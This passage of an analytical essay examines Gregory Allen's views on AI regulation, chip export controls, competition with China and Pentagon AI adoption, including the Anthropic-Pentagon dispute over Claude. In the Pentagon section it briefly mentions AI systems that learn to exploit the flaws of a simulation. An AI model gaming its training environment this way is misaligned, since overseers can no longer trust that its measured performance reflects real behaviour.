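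Allen often discussed AI safety regulation, but the episode descriptions don't include his conclusions. In the January 2026 CSIS episode *xAI's Latest Controversy and New York's New AI Safety Bill*, he discussed the politics of the RAISE Act and the final compromise.

His earlier arguments offer some clues. SB 53 resembles the reporting duty in Biden's order, which he described without objection, and published safety frameworks would help the bank officer in his example question a supplier. SB 1047 went well beyond anything he had proposed. But his worry about incompatible national standards could apply equally to state ones, a problem he explored with Dean Ball, then a researcher at the Mercatus Center, in CSIS's *The State and Local AI Regulation Landscape with Dean Ball*. The two laws already set different deadlines for reporting an incident. A large company can handle that fairly easily,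 but it would have far more trouble if the states disagreed about how to test a model.

Republicans in Congress and much of the AI industry want federal law to override, or preempt, the state rules. In 2025 House Republicans tried to bar states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. Allen discussed the proposal for about 18 minutes in CSIS's *AI in the “Big Beautiful Bill”*. The Senate later removed it by 99 votes to 1. That October, in CSIS's *Congressman Jay Obernolte on the Future of U.S. AI Regulation*, Allen discussed the prospects for another attempt with Obernolte, a California Republican and one of the leading House voices on AI.

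In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. The order cannot cancel a state law by itself. The administration has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute, or get Congress to pass a new statute. In his December 18 episode, Allen compared the final text with an earlier draft and discussed the legal and political obstacles.

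The second half of that episode comes closest to showing his view of regulation in general. He discussed a Reuters investigation into Meta's income from scammers' advertisements, and then what social media suggests about the risks of failing to regulate AI. CSIS wrote in the episode's title that Meta "Showcases Risks of Weak Tech Regulation". This suggests that Allen thinks leaving AI to the market could go badly, but a title is weak evidence and does not show which rules he would want.

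The Meta example also complicates his 2024 argument. The electric car comparison assumes that unsafe products lose customers, but a platform can profit from fraudulent advertisements that harm its users. Voluntary guidance is unlikely to be enough in that situation.

Allen heard the opposing case in March 2026, when he interviewed Jai Ramaswamy and Matt Perault of Andreessen Horowitz about the firm's policy on state and federal regulation. The firm publicly argues that governments should punish harmful uses of AI rather than regulate model development, because compliance costs fall hardest on start-ups. It also wants Congress, not the states, to set any rules for developing models.

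The point about start-ups is a reasonable objection to a broad law, but a much weaker one to the RAISE Act, which exempts developers with revenue below $500 million. Punishing misuse makes sense for fraud, where victims can sue and courts can order repayment, but a penalty after a pandemic would come too late. Allen's own warning about waiting for certainty is another reason not to rely on punishment after the fact.

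Later that month the White House published a framework for national AI legislation. Allen spent a little over half an hour of his March 24 episode on it and the reactions of experts and policymakers. The framework was a request to Congress and changed no law. Preemption of state laws has since lost ground. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), none of the three major frontier AI proposals before Congress would override stronger state laws.

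## How does he weigh safety against competition with China?

When Allen defended the AI Safety Institute in 2024, he treated safety as something that would help the United States lead. When he writes about chips and the armed forces he starts from American power, and safety gets much less space. He has not joined the two lines of thought in one text, but they fit together roughly like this:

1. Military power will depend on AI, so the United States has to lead in it.
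2. To lead, it must adopt AI quickly at home and keep the best chips away from China.
3. People adopt technology faster when they trust it, so safety work helps the leader.
4. If Washington drops the subject, as he warned during the Paris summit, China may take it up.

On this view, safety and leadership mostly support each other. Many people who worry about catastrophic risk would add a fifth step, that a country well ahead of its rivals has time to slow down and test. Allen does not include that step in his statement to the Senate or his interview about President Biden's chip rules, though it would have fitted in both.

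### The Senate statement

In late 2023 Senator Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, held a series of AI Insight Forums, each on a different subject. Allen, in *Written Statement of Gregory C. Allen*, told the forum on national security that leadership in AI would be "the foundation of military power" in this century. He thought the Defense Department's own policies and processes held it back more than the state of the technology did, and he asked Congress for four things:

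- steady funding for computing infrastructure that a whole service, or the whole department, can share;
- a few high-priority uses of AI and autonomy, chosen with the war in Ukraine in mind, each with its own funded program;
- looser rules on requirements and spending, so that commands in the field can help to develop and test systems;
- careers in which soldiers and civilians can earn promotion through skill with AI.

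He mentions safety once, when he describes his old job as speeding up the department's "ethical and safe adoption" of military AI. He does not discuss biological weapons, loss of control or any other catastrophic risk.

The forum's focus on national security explains much of this. Allen had three pages, he had come from the Pentagon, and the senators wanted to know what to fund. His emphasis doesn't show that he thought the risks were small, since he had made reducing catastrophic risk a policy goal in 2017 and would write a long paper on bioterrorism in 2025. But a biological attack is also a national security problem, so the forum's subject doesn't fully explain why he told Congress that faster military adoption mattered most. That choice is decent evidence of his priorities in front of that audience, but only weak evidence of his broader views.

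His third request, that AI systems get real-world testing and feedback from the people who would use them, has some bearing on safety. He wanted this mainly so that the systems would work, but in a weapon, working properly and being safe overlap a good deal.

### What a lead in chips would buy

Export controls could reduce catastrophic risk by giving American companies enough of a lead to be careful, or by denying computing power to people who would use it dangerously. Allen has made points that support both arguments, but he has not quite made either one himself.

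In a January 2025 interview with CSIS, Allen discussed the AI Diffusion Framework, Biden's attempt to control where in the world companies could build large AI data centers. He called it a "break glass in case of emergency" tool. By his account, the emergency was that OpenAI's o3 model had just scored about 85 percent on a test of novel reasoning, up from about 5 percent for the best models a month earlier. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic expected AI to match or pass human experts within a few years, and Biden's officials thought it was very important for America to get there before China. Allen presented this as the officials' reasoning and said in his own voice only that the measures were "admittedly" extreme. The reason he gave for them was strategic advantage, and he did not mention the danger that someone, American or Chinese, might build such a system badly.

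The rule sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close partners could buy as many chips as they liked. Countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, could buy none. Every other country could buy the equivalent of 50,000 Nvidia H100s, which were among the company's best AI chips at the time, or 100,000 if its government agreed to decouple from China in AI. Approved companies such as Microsoft could build beyond those limits, but they had to keep half of their AI computing power in the United States and meet strict physical and cyber security standards.

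Those security standards are the part of the rule most relevant to safety. Allen said they would make it harder to smuggle chips and harder for Chinese spies to steal "critical intellectual property". A data center that can keep out Chinese intelligence can probably also keep out a criminal group that wants to copy a model and remove its safeguards, though Allen did not argue for the rule on that basis.

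He also said that the policy would be "a disaster" unless the government made it much easier to build power plants for data centers at home. He wanted to slow China down while speeding America up, which complicates the idea that controls allow more time for caution. A bigger lead would let American companies be more careful, but they or the government would have to choose to use it that way, and the rule did not require them to.

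Allen was confident that the lead would last. Critics feared that if the United States refused to sell chips to some countries, those countries would buy from Huawei, China's best AI chip designer. Allen replied that most of the AI chips Huawei had ever sold were made by TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, which Huawei had deceived through shell companies. TSMC had since cut off such customers, and China's own best factory could process only about 20,000 advanced wafers a month, for phones and laptops as well as AI. He said most countries would have no AI chips to buy if they could not get American ones.

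The Trump administration scrapped the rule in May 2025 and later moved toward allowing direct chip sales to China. In January 2026, Allen and his CSIS colleague Sadie McCullough discussed the terms on which Nvidia could sell China its H200, a more powerful chip than the H100. Allen cited an estimate by two CNAS analysts that China could soon buy the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s, according to the machine transcript in StationLM's *The Future of Nvidia’s H200 in China and the Pentagon's New AI Strategy* (2026). The sellers would have to certify that no military or intelligence service would get access.

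He explained why critics thought that condition was worthless, and he did not rebut them. They argued that the Biden administration had banned sales to all of China because it found that earlier bans on particular users had failed completely. A Chinese company could lie to Nvidia about how it would use the chips, and Nvidia had no credible way to check. If the critics are right, chip controls can restrain the Chinese military only by restraining everyone else in China too, including hospitals and universities.

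Controls do even less about bioterrorism, the danger Allen has written about most. A would-be bioterrorist needs only access to a capable model that somebody else has trained, not 100,000 chips. In the same episode Allen described Alibaba's Qwen as "one of the best open source models in the entire world", and anyone can download it. Controls may delay the day when a model like that becomes dangerous in the hands of a novice, but they offer little protection after that.

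Allen's argument about time is stronger. Lin Junyang, who led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, had told a Chinese conference that American computing power was ten to a hundred times greater than China's. He put the chance of a Chinese company leading the world within three to five years at 20 percent, and called that optimistic. Alibaba was using most of its chips to serve its customers. Allen pointed out that researchers improve AI by running experiments, which need chips, so a company short of chips also falls behind in ideas. He granted that scarcity pushes Chinese engineers to be efficient, but he thought its effect on them was "almost all bad".

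Lin is not neutral, because his company wants to buy more Nvidia chips. Allen recognized this and speculated that such remarks might really be aimed at Xi Jinping, to warn him that Huawei could not meet China's needs. He also praised Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had compared the sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" even though Nvidia had recently invested in his company. Allen said Lin and Amodei were both making the case for export controls. He clearly found that case persuasive, though he again put it in terms of who would lead.

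A lead can also shrink. In February 2026 Allen covered a senior American official's claim that DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, had trained its next model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are more advanced than the H200. The official also said that DeepSeek had used distillation, training one model on the outputs of a better one. If the official is right, a Chinese company can close part of the gap without any breakthrough in chipmaking, and American companies have less time to be careful than one would expect from the chip figures.

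In December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* made recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, central to the debate over American controls. Allen's point about experiments applies more strongly here, because chips could then do some of the researchers' work as well as serve as their equipment. The leader might extend its lead faster, and both sides would have more reason to skip a safety test that delayed them by a month.

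### Talks with China

If neither country will slow down alone, they might agree on some limits together. Britain's decision to invite China to the Bletchley summit, which former prime minister Liz Truss criticized, was an early test of this idea. *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023) collects the main opinions. Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University thought China had to attend because it and the United States were the two major players in frontier AI. Robert Trager of Oxford pointed to the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Washington and Moscow both supported despite being enemies.

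Bill Drexel of CNAS was sceptical. American diplomats had told him that China kept subordinating shared problems, such as climate change and space debris, to its wider rivalry with the United States. He also thought talking about safety might buy Beijing time. He noted that America had itself declared "something close to economic war" with its chip controls.

Allen's position has to be inferred from his proposals. In 2017, he and Taniel Chan wanted the government to study which uses of AI a treaty might restrict, and a worthwhile treaty would need to include China. His Pentagon job included meetings with the Chinese military. Neither fact shows whether he approved of inviting China to the Bletchley summit. His detailed proposals in 2024 were for a network of safety institutes whose founding members were all American allies or partners. He therefore put most of his effort into coordination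 among those countries, which is compatible with talking to Beijing but doesn't depend on it.

Trager doubted that this approach would be enough, telling Henshall that many people in the US government hoped export restrictions would take care of AI governance and that there were "real reasons to question that". His doubt seems justified for catastrophic risk, because an epidemic that began with a Chinese model would reach the United States too, and a network without China has no access to Chinese models before their release.

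Drexel, though sceptical, suggested one way controls and cooperation could fit together. If China's leaders decided they could not keep up, they might want strict international rules to slow the Americans down. Lin's estimate shows that at least one prominent Chinese engineer thinks his side will probably stay behind. His government seems less convinced, and leaders who expect to catch up have little reason to bargain for limits. Chinese customs stopped H200s at the border the day after the United States published its terms. One explanation Allen considered was that Huawei had persuaded Beijing, perhaps misleadingly, that China could manage without them.

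### Speed and safeguards at the Pentagon

Safety and speed conflict most openly in Allen's comments on military adoption of AI. On January 9, 2026, the Pentagon published a six-page AI strategy in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded a "wartime approach" to "blockers", the rules and procedures that slow AI projects down. Hegseth created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement that Congress had not written into law.

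StationLM's transcript shows that Allen was delighted with much of it. He remembered having to beg other offices for data. He called the department's cybersecurity approval process for new software "truly awful", saying that it addressed a real problem but "the cure is probably worse than the disease". He said earlier administrations had added money and staff when they should have removed the obstacles. He had made the same complaint to the Senate.

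He did accept that the worries behind the approval process were legitimate and that somebody had to deal with them in a better way. But he read out Hegseth's list of blockers, which included "test and evaluation and certification", without objecting. Three weeks later, in his conversation about the International AI Safety Report, he worried that tests of frontier models might be too weak to predict how the models would behave. The two positions are compatible if the Pentagon replaces slow tests with fast, good ones, but not if it simply waives testing.

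To show what a wartime attitude can achieve, Allen cited Ukraine, whose forces have adopted AI quickly because they have "a very different approach to risk". Ukraine is an awkward model for a country at peace, because Ukrainians accept unreliable weapons when the alternative may be losing the war, whereas the United States can usually take another month to test. According to StationLM's summary, the episode also covered some of the dangers, including unreliable AI agents in critical missions and systems that learn to exploit the flaws of a simulation. Also according to the summary, Hegseth wanted new commercial models in use within 30 days of their release, which leaves little time to check whether they are secure.

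### The dispute over Claude

Within weeks the Pentagon was in a public dispute with Anthropic, one of its main AI suppliers. Anthropic's Claude was the first frontier model cleared for classified work, but the company refused to let the military use it for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that attack without human oversight. WBUR's *Why the Pentagon wants AI without guardrails* (2026) reports that Hegseth ordered the department to label the company a supply chain risk, and that American forces used Claude in strikes on Iran a day later.

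The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed less on substance than their public dispute suggested. According to Fortune (2026), the Pentagon's spokesman said it had no interest in mass surveillance, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. It wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes" and did not accept that a supplier could set narrower limits. Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on March 4. Later that month, a judge in California largely blocked the designation, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute Is a Test of Control* (2026), which argued that neither side was quite right about who should control AI.

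Allen covered the dispute in two episodes. The first, CSIS's *Inside Anthropic's Standoff with the Pentagon and What It Means for Military AI*, came out on February 25. It covered the best arguments for each side and what would happen if Hegseth used the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. On March 11, Allen and his colleague Matt Mande discussed Anthropic's lawsuits and the use of Claude in Iran. The published summaries of both episodes are neutral.

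Allen's earlier arguments support both sides. He has spent years trying to remove obstacles to military AI, and a supplier's veto is another. But part of Amodei's case was that today's systems were "nowhere near reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons, which is close to Allen's own concern about tests that fail to predict real behavior. The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles also required AI to be reliable and people to be able to switch it off. Someone could consistently agree with Amodei that the technology isn't ready and with Hegseth that elected governments, not companies, should decide when it is.

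Allen's premise that AI leadership is the foundation of military power also counts against the way Hegseth handled the dispute. Steven Levy of *Wired* told WBUR that people in the military considered Claude more reliable than the model from Elon Musk's xAI, one of the possible replacements. If that premise is right, cutting off the supplier the military prefers seriously harms the military for the sake of a contract dispute.
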